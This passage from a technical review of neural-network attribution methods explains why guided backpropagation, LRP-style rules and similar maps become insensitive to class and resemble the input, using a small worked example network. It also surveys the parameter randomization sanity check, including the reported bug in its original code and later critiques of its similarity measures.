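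The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, DeconvNet or RectGrad, because their backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices. These methods multiply the signal by the network's ordinary weights, including the negative ones, and then apply a nonlinear step. Rectification leaves only non-negative signals at a ReLU layer, so the signals for two classes are at most 90° apart there, but the negative weights below can spread them apart again. All three methods still converged in the measurements, and Sixt and colleagues refer to a separate analysis for the reason.

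PatternNet, another modified method, converges for a different reason. It replaces each unit's weights with an estimate of the signal that the unit detects, which depends on how the unit's inputs vary together. These estimates are all biased towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the matrix of estimates was more than six times the second largest. PatternNet is designed to recover the signal in the data, so Sixt and colleagues suggest that convergence may even be desirable.

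They also suggest why more researchers had not noticed the problem. MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images usually contain one main object, so a map that ignores the class can still highlight the right area. If a map looks wrong, users can easily blame the network. Some applications may not need the upper layers. For instance, local features in a brain scan can be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease if nothing else in the image points to a different diagnosis. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets modified maps as the input information a network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs.

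### Why DeepLIFT keeps the class information

DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a reference, also changes the backward pass, but it did not converge. Shrikumar and colleagues define a multiplier for each connection as the contribution to the difference in the output divided by the difference in the input. Multipliers combine through a chain rule, as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough.

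In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At a ReLU, Rescale, the simpler version of DeepLIFT, uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its pre-activation. With a reference of (0, 0), this ratio is 1 for every active unit in the example network and 0 for the inactive one. Rescale therefore gives the same maps as gradient times input, (−2, 5) for A and (6, −5) for B.

The other version, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately at each ReLU. At (2, 1), the pre-activation of h₂ consists of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Adding the 2 first raises the output by 2, but adding it after the −1 raises the output by only 1, so x₁ gets the average, 1.5. Adding the −1 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so x₂ gets −0.5. The two scores add up to the output of h₂, which is 1.

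DeepLIFT then passes a positive and a negative signal down through each linear layer and lets them mix. A negative signal passing through a negative weight joins the positive signal below. This keeps evidence that the positive-relevance rule and guided backpropagation both lose, such as the support x₂ gives logit A by suppressing h₂.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing kept DeepLIFT from converging. They changed the rule so that the positive signal used only positive weights and the negative signal only negative weights, which made each signal depend on its own product of matrices. As the theory predicted, this version converged, and it was among the fastest to do so. This is strong evidence that separating positive and negative contributions is harmless as long as they can still affect each other.

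Tests by Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest that DeepLIFT distinguishes between classes well. In one, they erased up to 20% of the pixels in an MNIST digit to make the network classify it as another digit, choosing the pixels whose scores differed most between the two classes. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule worked best among the backpropagation methods they compared, and guided backpropagation did poorly. In another, they trained a network to detect binding sites for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in simulated DNA. Guided backpropagation times input gave positive scores to TAL1 sites even when applied to the GATA1 output.

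### Alpha-beta, composite and contrastive rules

Several variants of the positive-relevance rule bring back some negative relevance. The table shows how three of them separate the two classes in the example network.

| Rule | Logit A | Logit B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1 | (−8, 20) | (7.33, −6.33) | −0.89 |
| Composite: basic rule at the top layer, positive-relevance rule below | (1.67, 1.33) | (1.67, −0.67) | 0.49 |
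| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | (0, 0.33) | (0.33, 0) | 0 |

The alpha-beta rule separates A and B about as well as gradient times input does, but its scores for A add up to 12 instead of 3, because some units have no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones. The separation also fades with depth. Sixt and colleagues found that the rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1, and that it converged considerably on ResNet-50 with α = 5 and β = 4. The larger values preserved more class information on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

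Composite rules use the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers at the top of the network and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the relevance that reaches the convolutional layers still depends on the class. From there down, however, the maps converge locally, so the upper layers can strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but cannot change which details stand out within an area.

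ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the average pooling below it passes the same signal to every position. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix information from the whole image. The composite rule therefore did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50. It is most useful for finding the general area that supports a class in a network like VGG-16.

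Contrastive rules subtract a map of evidence against the class from the ordinary map for that class. Zhang and colleagues create a second output with the original weights negated, so an "elephant" output gets a "not elephant" counterpart. They pass the difference between the two signals down the network and keep only the positive scores at the end. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map highlighted the elephant more clearly.

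For logit A, the original output sends its signal to g₁ and the negated output to g₂. The difference between their maps is (0.67, 0.33) − (1, 0) = (−0.33, 0.33), which becomes (0, 0.33) when the negative entry is set to zero. For logit B, the result is (0.33, 0). The contrast correctly identifies x₂ as the evidence for A and x₁ as the evidence for B, which the original rule did not do.

Both maps in the subtraction still pass through the same non-negative matrices below the top layer. Each map sums to 1, so if the product of these matrices had rank one, the maps would be identical and their difference would be zero everywhere. In a real network, the contrastive map is the small difference that remains. Stopping at an intermediate layer should help, because the signal then passes through fewer matrices. Gu and colleagues' contrastive version of LRP, which subtracts the map for all the other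 logits, has the same weakness. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods increase class sensitivity but don't solve the convergence problem.

### Attribution as a game between two players

*Playing the Network Backward* derives both the gradient and the alpha-beta rules from signed paths. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players, one representing support for the output and the other opposition, move a token from the output to the inputs.

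In the game for the gradient, the player whose turn it is chooses at each hidden unit whether to stop or continue. The best strategy is to continue only at units that are active in the forward mask. If play continues, the token moves to one of the unit's inputs with probability proportional to the absolute weight, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. Multiplying by the sum of the unit's absolute weights at each step recovers the original weight sizes.

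For example, logit A has weights of 2 and −1, so the token moves to g₁ with probability 2/3. It then moves to h₁ with probability 1/3, and from there to x₁ with probability 1/2. The sums of the absolute weights at these steps are 3, 3 and 2. The path therefore counts as 3 × 3 × 2 × (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 2, which is the product of its weights. Adding up the paths for each player gives (2, 5) for support and (3, 0) for opposition. Subtracting opposition from support gives the gradient, (−1, 5).

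In the version for alpha-beta rules, the players choose the route. A term in the game rewards them for spreading their choices, and at its standard setting they choose each connection with probability proportional to its contribution. Positive and negative connections form separate streams, weighted by α and β, and taking a negative connection passes the turn to the opponent. If β is 0, the opponent never gets a turn, and the game becomes the random walk of Excitation Backprop. In these terms, the positive-relevance rule leaves out the opposition that the gradient subtracts from support.

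Researchers can also use the framework to compare two backward passes by their paths instead of their maps. When they randomized a network's trained weights layer by layer from the top, the distribution of paths changed as soon as they randomized the top layer, and it soon differed from the original about as much as it did for a fully random network. Yet on ViT-B/16, an image classifier based on attention, the standard alpha-beta map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after all the weights were random. The backward pass can therefore change a great deal without a matching change in the map, because different paths can lead to the same pixels.

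*Playing the Network Backward* also tests new rules made by changing the game, for example by concentrating the token on the strongest routes or avoiding noise-sensitive units. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 on 565 ImageNet photographs. The first column measures how much of the attribution falls on the object, and higher is better. The second measures the output that remains as the most important pixels are removed, and the third measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for both.

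| Map | On the object | Pixel removal | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Standard alpha-beta rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| AttnLRP, an LRP method for attention | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Game rule tuned for location | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned rule places the most attribution on the object, but it does worse than the standard alpha-beta rule on the other two measures. A version tuned for pixel removal improved its score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. A network can use the background as evidence, so a map that concentrates on the object may leave out part of what influenced the output.

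The tuned rule also scored clearly higher on location than the best other method on VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613), but only slightly higher on ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711). On Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, it scored 0.459 with ViT-B/16, against 0.413 for the best other method. None of these scores directly measures how much a map changes when the user chooses a different class.

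The derivations are exact only for ReLU networks and for attention layers whose attention pattern stays fixed during the backward pass. They also do not show that a network works like a game, since other games could describe the same calculation. The positive-relevance rule still converges when derived this way, because the game reproduces the same matrices.

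## Random networks and the resemblance of masked maps to the input

Guided backpropagation also gives nearly the same map for every class, which the convergence theorem in *When Explanations Lie* does not explain. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain it by analysing networks with random weights. In a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image for every logit, while the plain gradient gives random noise. A random network has learned nothing about its classes, so a clear picture from it cannot explain a learned decision.

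### Why active units point towards the input

A unit without a bias is active when the angle between its weight vector and the input is less than 90°. Adding the active units' weight vectors with positive multipliers therefore gives a vector that is also less than 90° from the input.

Suppose the input is (1, 0) and two active units have the weight vectors (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which point 30° to either side of it. If both units have an output weight of 1 to the logit, the gradient is (1.74, 0), which points in the same direction as the input. If the second unit has an output weight of −1 instead, the gradient is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the input. Guided backpropagation drops the second unit's term because its output weight is negative, and gives (0.87, 0.5), which is 30° from the input.

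The forward mask also affects the result. Suppose two more units have the opposite weight vectors, (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5), and all four output weights are 1. The new units are inactive, so the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both exclude them and give (1.74, 0). The DeconvNet rule includes them, and the four vectors sum to (0, 0).

In a network with many random units, the weight vectors point in all directions equally often. Each active unit's weight vector is as likely as its mirror image across the input, so the parts perpendicular to the input cancel on average. In two dimensions, if every weight vector has length 1, the average over the active units points along the input and has length 2/π, or about 0.64.

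Part of this argument holds for any weights, including trained ones, as long as the first layer has no biases. The dot product of a map with the input is then the sum, over first-layer units, of each unit's masked signal times its pre-activation. Under guided backpropagation, both factors are positive at every unit that passes its signal, so the angle between the map and the input is less than 90° unless the map is zero everywhere. With biases, a unit can be active even when its weight vector points away from the input, so the angle can exceed 90°.

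### Input alignment in the example network

Input alignment is the cosine of the angle between a map and the input. It measures how closely the two match, regardless of their size. Etmann and colleagues instead multiply the absolute value of this cosine by the length of the input. The table gives the values for the example network at (2, 1).

| Map | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.08 |
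| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| DeconvNet | 0.45 | undefined, because the map is zero |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Positive-relevance rule | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Guided backpropagation has a higher input alignment than the gradient for both logits. Its map for A uses only h₁, whose weight vector (1, 1) is close to the input, and its map for B uses only h₂, whose weight vector (1, −1) is much further from it. The positive-relevance map for A is (2, 1), the same as the input.

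This network has too few units for much averaging, so the result depends on the particular weights. At the input (1, 2), the gradient of A is (1, 3), with an input alignment of 0.99, and the guided map is (0, 4), with an alignment of 0.89. Masking therefore reduces the alignment for A, but it raises the alignment for B from −0.14 to 0.32. At (2, 1), the two guided maps are perpendicular to each other, so the maps for the two classes are clearly different. A network needs many units for its maps to resemble the input regardless of class.

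### The random convolutional network

Nie and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. They treat the image as a vector of length 1 and cut it into overlapping patches of the same size as the filters. If yⱼ is patch j and wᵢ is filter i, then

logit = sum over i and j of Vᵢⱼ × ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ).

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Vᵢⱼ is the weight from filter i's response at patch j to the chosen logit. The network has no biases, and all its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

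In the backward pass, guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by max(0, Vᵢⱼ), adds up the results at each patch, and puts the sum back at the patch's position in the image. The proof works out what this sum looks like:

1. With many filters, the average over the filters is close to its expected value.
2. V and w are independent, so the expected value of their product is the product of two separate expected values.
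3. The expected value of max(0, Vᵢⱼ) is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, for every logit. The choice of class disappears at this step.
4. An active filter is equally likely to point to either side of the patch. If inactive filters count as zero, the expected filter is c/√(2π) times the patch divided by its length.

Each position therefore receives a copy of its own patch. Away from the border, every pixel belongs to the same number of patches, so the copies add up to a multiple of the image.

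The last step requires all the patches to have the same length, but in most photographs they do not. Suppose one patch is (0.6, 0.8) and another is (0.06, 0.08). Step 4 divides each by its length, so both become (0.6, 0.8). If the patches do not overlap, the map shows the faint patch as strongly as the bright one. Without the equal-length assumption, the proof therefore gives an image with its local contrast evened out, which can still look very much like the original.

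The same calculation explains why the other rules fail in this network. For the plain gradient, V keeps its sign and has an expected value of zero. For DeconvNet, the multiplier is positive on average, but the inactive filters cancel the active ones.

| Rule | Expected multiplier from V | Expected filter | Expected signal at the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | towards the patch | 0 |
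| DeconvNet | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | towards the patch | towards the patch |

The gradient and DeconvNet maps do not vanish, because a sum of N random numbers with mean zero is rarely exactly zero. By the central limit theorem, these sums are approximately Gaussian. Nie and colleagues conclude that both maps look like random noise after rescaling. This is the correct result for the gradient, because the logit of a random network depends on random weights, and so does its derivative.

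### Filters, patches and local connections

The guided map is clear only if its expected value is large compared with its random variation. The part that points towards a patch grows in proportion to N, while the random part grows only in proportion to √N. If p is the number of weights in a filter, a rough calculation for a single patch gives

input alignment ≈ 1 / √(1 + π²p/N).

The number of filters must therefore be much larger than the number of inputs to each filter. Nie and colleagues give a similar bound, in which the number needed grows in proportion to p. For a 3 × 3 filter with three colour channels, on the order of 1,000 filters keep the estimation error below 0.1. The table applies the formula above to three cases.

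| Layer | Inputs per unit, p | Filters or units, N | Approximate alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 colour filters | 27 | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 7 × 7 colour filters | 147 | 256 | 0.39 |
| Fully connected, 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 4,096 | 0.05 |

Overlapping patches improve the map further in convolutional layers. If the 7 × 7 filters move two pixels at a time, each pixel lies in about 12 patches. Averaging over these patches would raise the alignment from 0.39 to about 0.8 if their errors were independent.

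Nie and colleagues tested the second and third cases on a photograph of a tabby cat. In the convolutional network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In the fully connected network, all three methods produced noise.

Adding filters or hidden units made the guided map clearer. Even with its input shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, however, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still gave a less clear map than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clear pictures therefore depend on local connections as well as on the two masks. None of these networks had been trained, so the difference comes from the architecture alone.

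### How max pooling helps DeconvNet

A DeconvNet map of the random network becomes recognisable when a max-pooling layer follows the ReLU. Inactive units output zero, so the largest value in a pooling region almost always belongs to an active unit. Sending the signal back to that unit has nearly the same effect as applying the forward mask.

The match is imperfect in two ways. If every unit in a region is inactive, one of them still receives the signal, and if several are active, only the largest receives it. If a region has four units, each with an independent 50% chance of being active, all four are inactive in one region out of 16, while just over half of the active units receive no signal. The second error is more common but less harmful, because a positive sum of the remaining active filters still points towards the patch.

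Adding more filters can remove the random variation in guided backpropagation, but not these errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that the errors cause the texture-like patterns often visible in DeconvNet maps. In their experiment, max pooling did not change the noisy gradient or the clear guided map.

*Striving for Simplicity* describes the pattern of active ReLUs as a substitute for pooling positions in guided backpropagation. In a random network, pooling positions can also substitute for the ReLU pattern, though less well.

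### Deeper random networks

Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks by examining the backward signal that reaches the first hidden layer. They argue that its entries are approximately independent Gaussians with mean zero, like V in the shallow network, so the same proof applies and depth makes little difference. In their test of a VGG-16 network with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient was noise.

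The argument for a mean of zero is doubtful for guided backpropagation. It treats each weight as independent of the gate of the unit it feeds, because a single weight has only a small effect on that gate. But a weight from an active unit is slightly more likely to be positive if the unit above it is also active, and these slight differences add up over many units to produce the picture in the shallow network.

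Applying the shallow proof to an upper layer shows instead that the expected signal points towards the activations of the layer below. In a rough calculation for two layers of equal width, the average signal at a typical active unit is nearly half the size of its random variation. The signal therefore starts to resemble the network's activations well before it reaches the image.

This correction strengthens the main conclusion. At each layer, one part of the backward signal depends on the logit, and another follows the forward activations regardless of the logit. The backward mask keeps the units that receive positive signals, and the next layer down adds another part that follows its own activations. The maps for different classes can therefore become more alike as the signal passes down through more layers, even though the backward pass still uses negative weights.

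### RectGrad and the positive-relevance rule

The mirror-image argument needs only a weaker assumption than Gaussian weights. It works for any isotropic distribution, which means one that favours no direction.

The argument also covers RectGrad if its threshold is not negative. A unit and its mirror image across the input have the same activation, so for a given signal RectGrad keeps both or neither. The parts perpendicular to the input therefore still cancel on average.

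A higher threshold also tends to keep the units whose weight vectors point most directly towards the input. In two dimensions, with weight vectors of length 1, the average weight vector of all active units has a length of 0.64. Keeping only units with at least half the maximum activation removes those more than 60° from the input and raises the length to 0.83. But this leaves a third fewer units to average, so a very high threshold can make the map rougher.

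The positive-relevance rule gives a similar result for a different reason. It divides relevance among inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, and with random weights, the positive part of a weight has about the same average for every input. Over many units, an input's total share is therefore roughly proportional to its value, so an input of 2 receives about twice as much relevance as an input of 1. This requires non-negative inputs, and activations after a ReLU are always non-negative.

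This rule produces the same pattern for every class. In a random network with many units, that pattern is approximately the input to the layer where the backward pass stops. The convergence theorem does not require random weights, and in a trained network the pattern can look quite different from that input.

The averaging argument does not apply directly to trained networks, because training gives the weights preferred directions.

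### What changes with training

The guided maps of a trained VGG-16 keep edges and other details of the photograph but lose much of the background. Mahendran and Vedaldi had earlier described the same effect in AlexNet.

Nie and colleagues explain the missing parts of the map by how the trained filters are oriented. Random filters point in all directions, so every patch activates about half of them. Trained filters cover only some directions and leave gaps, which they call "dead zones", where a patch activates no filter and disappears from the map. First-layer filters in image networks often detect edges, so a patch without edges is likely to disappear.

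This can also remove the colour of an object's interior. An edge filter whose weights add up to zero does not respond to an area of constant colour, just as x₁ − x₂ is zero when both inputs are equal. The map may then show the outline of a red car but not its colour. Other filters can respond to colour, so how much colour remains depends on the network.

To find out which layers remove the background, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided map lost more of the background. Once they had loaded the first layer of the fifth convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference.

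They also loaded all the trained weights except those of one layer, and judged the resulting maps by eye. Randomizing the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a layer in the third block gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth block gave a clean map without the background. The early layers therefore affect the map most, while the fully connected layers, which combine features into class scores, have hardly any effect.

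The guided maps also looked much like the output of a simple vertical edge detector, which subtracts the value of the left neighbour from each pixel. However, the edge detector highlighted every horizontal change in brightness, while the guided maps left out some background patches. The results on ResNet-50 were similar, apart from a grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues suspect comes from the skip connections.

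Nie and colleagues' explanation of why the trained map does not depend on the class is less convincing. They compared the weights of two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The two histograms were very similar, and they infer from this that every unit in that layer has nearly the same guided map. Any positive mixture of the units would then give that map too.

But a histogram doesn't show which input each weight applies to. In the example network, h₂ and h₃ have the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their histograms are identical even though the units respond to opposite differences between the inputs. Similar histograms therefore do not establish similar maps, and evidence that trained guided maps ignore the class has to come from comparing the maps directly.

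### Comparing maps for different classes

Nie and colleagues made this comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing two logits at random for each photograph and measuring the distance between the two logits' maps. On average, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps changed slightly more than those of guided backpropagation.

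They take this as evidence that the gradient is class-sensitive, which is correct if class sensitivity only means that the map changes with the logit. But the gradient also passes the test in the random network, where the logits are unrelated to real classes and the gradient maps are noise. Two unrelated noise patterns are far apart, so a large distance does not show that a map highlights the evidence for each class. A small distance is more informative, because a map that hardly changes between classes cannot explain why the network scores one higher than another.

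In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. As in Kim and colleagues' similar test of RectGrad, flipped ReLU gates may explain part of the change in the gradient.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab tested whether discarding negative signals causes the insensitivity in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020). They compared each masked rule with a version that keeps both positive and negative signals. For guided backpropagation this version is the plain gradient, and for the positive-relevance rule it is the basic LRP rule. For RectGrad, they kept a unit if the product of its activation and its signal exceeded the threshold in absolute value.

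They used VGG-16 and photographs from Pascal VOC. They compared the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes by the rank correlation of their local edge patterns, where 1 means the same ranking. They also used photographs with several kinds of object for a pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on the right object. The usual version makes a separate map for each class in the photograph. Their restricted version always uses the map for the top class, so a class-sensitive method should do worse on it.

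| Map | Correlation between classes | Pointing accuracy, separate maps | Pointing accuracy, one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad with both signs | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| Positive-relevance rule | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Basic LRP rule | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |

All three masked rules have a correlation of 0.99, and restoring the negative signals lowers it for each. These pairs are better evidence about the cause than a comparison of unrelated methods, because the two rules in each pair differ mainly in how they treat sign. RectGrad's correlation is still 0.72 with both signs, so selecting units with large activations may also make its maps more alike.

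Kim and colleagues had the impression that RectGrad's maps often changed with the predicted class. Khakzar and colleagues' result differs, perhaps because they changed only the logit and kept the same photograph.

The gradient appears less class-specific in the pointing game than in the correlations. Its accuracy falls by 7.6 percentage points when one map is used for every class, compared with 1.2 for guided backpropagation, but that single map still succeeds 45.1% of the time. Khakzar and colleagues also found many photographs in which the gradient seemed to highlight the same object for different classes. Letting negative signals through makes the maps change with the class, but it does not guarantee that they highlight the chosen one.

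Discarding signs has a similar effect in Grad-CAM, which forms a coarse map from a weighted sum of a layer's feature maps. Khakzar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between maps for different classes when they used the usual signed sum over the last convolutional layer. When they took absolute values before adding, the correlation rose to 0.69, and to at least 0.94 at earlier layers. These maps also highlighted the salient objects whatever the class. Preventing cancellation can therefore make a map resemble the image even when the method does not change the backward pass at a ReLU.

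### Image recovery or information the network used

Nie and colleagues describe guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as partial image recovery that is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This description is fair for a random network, because in the proof the map recovers only the image and does not depend on the class.

For a trained network, a guided map can show something about the network that an edge detector cannot, such as which parts of the background activate few of its filters. The trained convolutional filters determine which patches remain in the map, and the classifier relies on the responses of the same filters. The map depends on how the network processes the image, but not much on which class the user asks about.

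A more favourable interpretation is that masked maps show which input information the network used. This explains why the maps of trained networks leave out parts of the image and why they can be useful without being class-sensitive.

But information can reach an active unit without affecting the output. In the example network, information about x₁ reaches h₁, but g₁ does not depend on x₁ near (2, 1) because h₂ cancels the effect of x₁ through h₁. The guided map of g₁ is still (1, 1) because the rule deletes h₂.

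A low score also does not prove that a feature had no effect on the output. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the guided map is zero for two inputs that both raise the output. The map is better described as showing input patterns that reach the output through active units with positive backward signals.

The two interpretations also suggest different conclusions from a network with random weights. Random filters can still pass detailed information about the image to later layers, so a map of the transmitted information should still resemble the image when random weights replace trained ones. But if all the first-layer weights from one region of the image are set to zero, guided backpropagation gives that region a score of zero in both random and trained networks. A masked map may therefore be insensitive to the values of many weights and still depend on which connections the network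 has.

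## The parameter randomization test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison between trained and random networks into a general test of attribution methods. The parameter randomization test replaces trained weights with random ones and checks whether the attribution map changes. If it stays the same, the map does not depend on the replaced weights, so it cannot help with tasks that depend on them, such as debugging a trained network.

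### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts with the output layer, then randomizes each layer below it in turn until no trained weights remain. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original map for the same image. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on.

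They also tested the effect of the training labels by training a network until it fitted more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the method cannot explain any relationship between images and labels. For example, if replacing the real diagnoses for a set of CT scans with random ones and retraining left a scan's map unchanged, the map would not explain how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

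Suppose the first stage of cascading randomization replaces the example network's weights for logit A, (2, −1), with the random values (3, 2). At the input (2, 1), the logit rises from 3 to 8, and g₂'s contribution to it changes from negative to positive.

| Map for logit A | Original weights | Random top layer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (−2, 5) | (4, 4) | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | (−1, 5) | (2, 4) | 0.79 |
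| DeconvNet | (0, 4) | (−2, 8) | 0.97 |
| Positive-relevance rule | (2, 1) | (6, 2) | 0.99 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 1.00 |

The guided map keeps the same direction. This happens whenever the new weight of g₁ is positive and at least as large as the weight of g₂, because h₁ is then the only unit that passes signal to the inputs. If the new weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the condition holds in 37.5% of draws. The gradient keeps its direction only if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones.

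### Networks and similarity measures

For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used a trained Inception v3 network, which they randomized in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, and the fully connected network classified 98.7% correctly.

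They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one between the signed scores and one between their absolute values. For ImageNet only, they also used SSIM and the correlation between histograms of edge directions in each part of the map.

To find out what counts as a low value, they compared Gaussian noise with the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs. On average, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. A value well above zero therefore means two maps share some structure, though not necessarily structure a person would notice.

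### The original results

Adebayo and colleagues report most of their results as curves and example images. The plain gradient changed substantially under cascading randomization, and they concluded that it passes the test. They concluded the same for Grad-CAM.

Guided backpropagation failed the test. According to the paper, its maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized, and barely changed when a single layer was. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap, also failed. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided map was almost indistinguishable from the one produced with random weights.

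The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a person who sees an object's outline in a map may take it as confirmation that the network used the object.

Training on random labels had a more visible effect on guided backpropagation, but its maps still gave positive scores to most of an MNIST digit. Someone who saw only these maps could easily believe that they explained a competent classifier. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially in this test.

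Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed higher, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomized.

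The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, roughly like a handwritten digit. Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise gives two maps whose signed scores have a correlation of 0. Their absolute scores have a correlation of about 0.58, because the same pixels are zero in both. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also reports that multiplying by the input keeps maps similar regardless of the weights. It adds that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

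Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can outline objects. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights through which it reaches active units. In a uniform area, the nine units around a pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the scores differ and the edge becomes visible. The random network that Nie and colleagues analysed gives noise because it has many filters and random output weights that cancel.

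### The error in the guided maps

The guided backpropagation results were partly wrong. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf repeated the test for *When Explanations Lie*, they got different guided maps and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps from changing when the randomization reached the early layers.

In the corrected test, guided maps change when early layers are random. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that randomizing the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 blurs the map. The original claim that guided maps never change is too strong. The X-ray comparison also needs caution, because all the layers in its network were random, including the early ones.

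The insensitivity to later layers remains after the correction. On VGG-16, guided maps stayed identical when the last layer was randomized. Sixt and colleagues found that SSIM stayed close to 1 for a group of modified methods even after some convolutional layers were randomized. They list guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad and the positive-relevance rule among the methods that fail. DeepLIFT was the only modified method they tested that passed.

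Their version of the test also allows for a change of sign. Randomizing the last layer sometimes made the new logit negative, which turned a positive-relevance map into its negative. An ordinary comparison would count this as a large change, although the pattern was the same. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

### Noise as an advantage

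Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, dispute the use of the test to rank methods. They start from the finding that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do worse than the gradient in randomization tests but better in tests that cover up parts of the image.

For the second kind of test, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. In each photograph, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with a blurred copy. If the highest scores mark the pixels that matter, the network's output should fall quickly. It fell considerably faster with guided backpropagation than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

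Binder and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the similarity measures, which favour noisy maps. One factor in SSIM compares the variation in two maps, A and B:

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. If the covariance is not negative, this factor is smallest when it is zero. Two patches of unrelated noise therefore get almost the lowest possible similarity. Binder and colleagues prove corresponding results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps, so changing the measure does not solve the problem.

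Noise can even hide a complete failure. Suppose a method produces the same picture whatever the weights are, but adds noise that changes with the weights. Without the noise, the maps before and after randomization would have a correlation of 1. If the noise has nine times the variance of the picture, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the method appears to pass.

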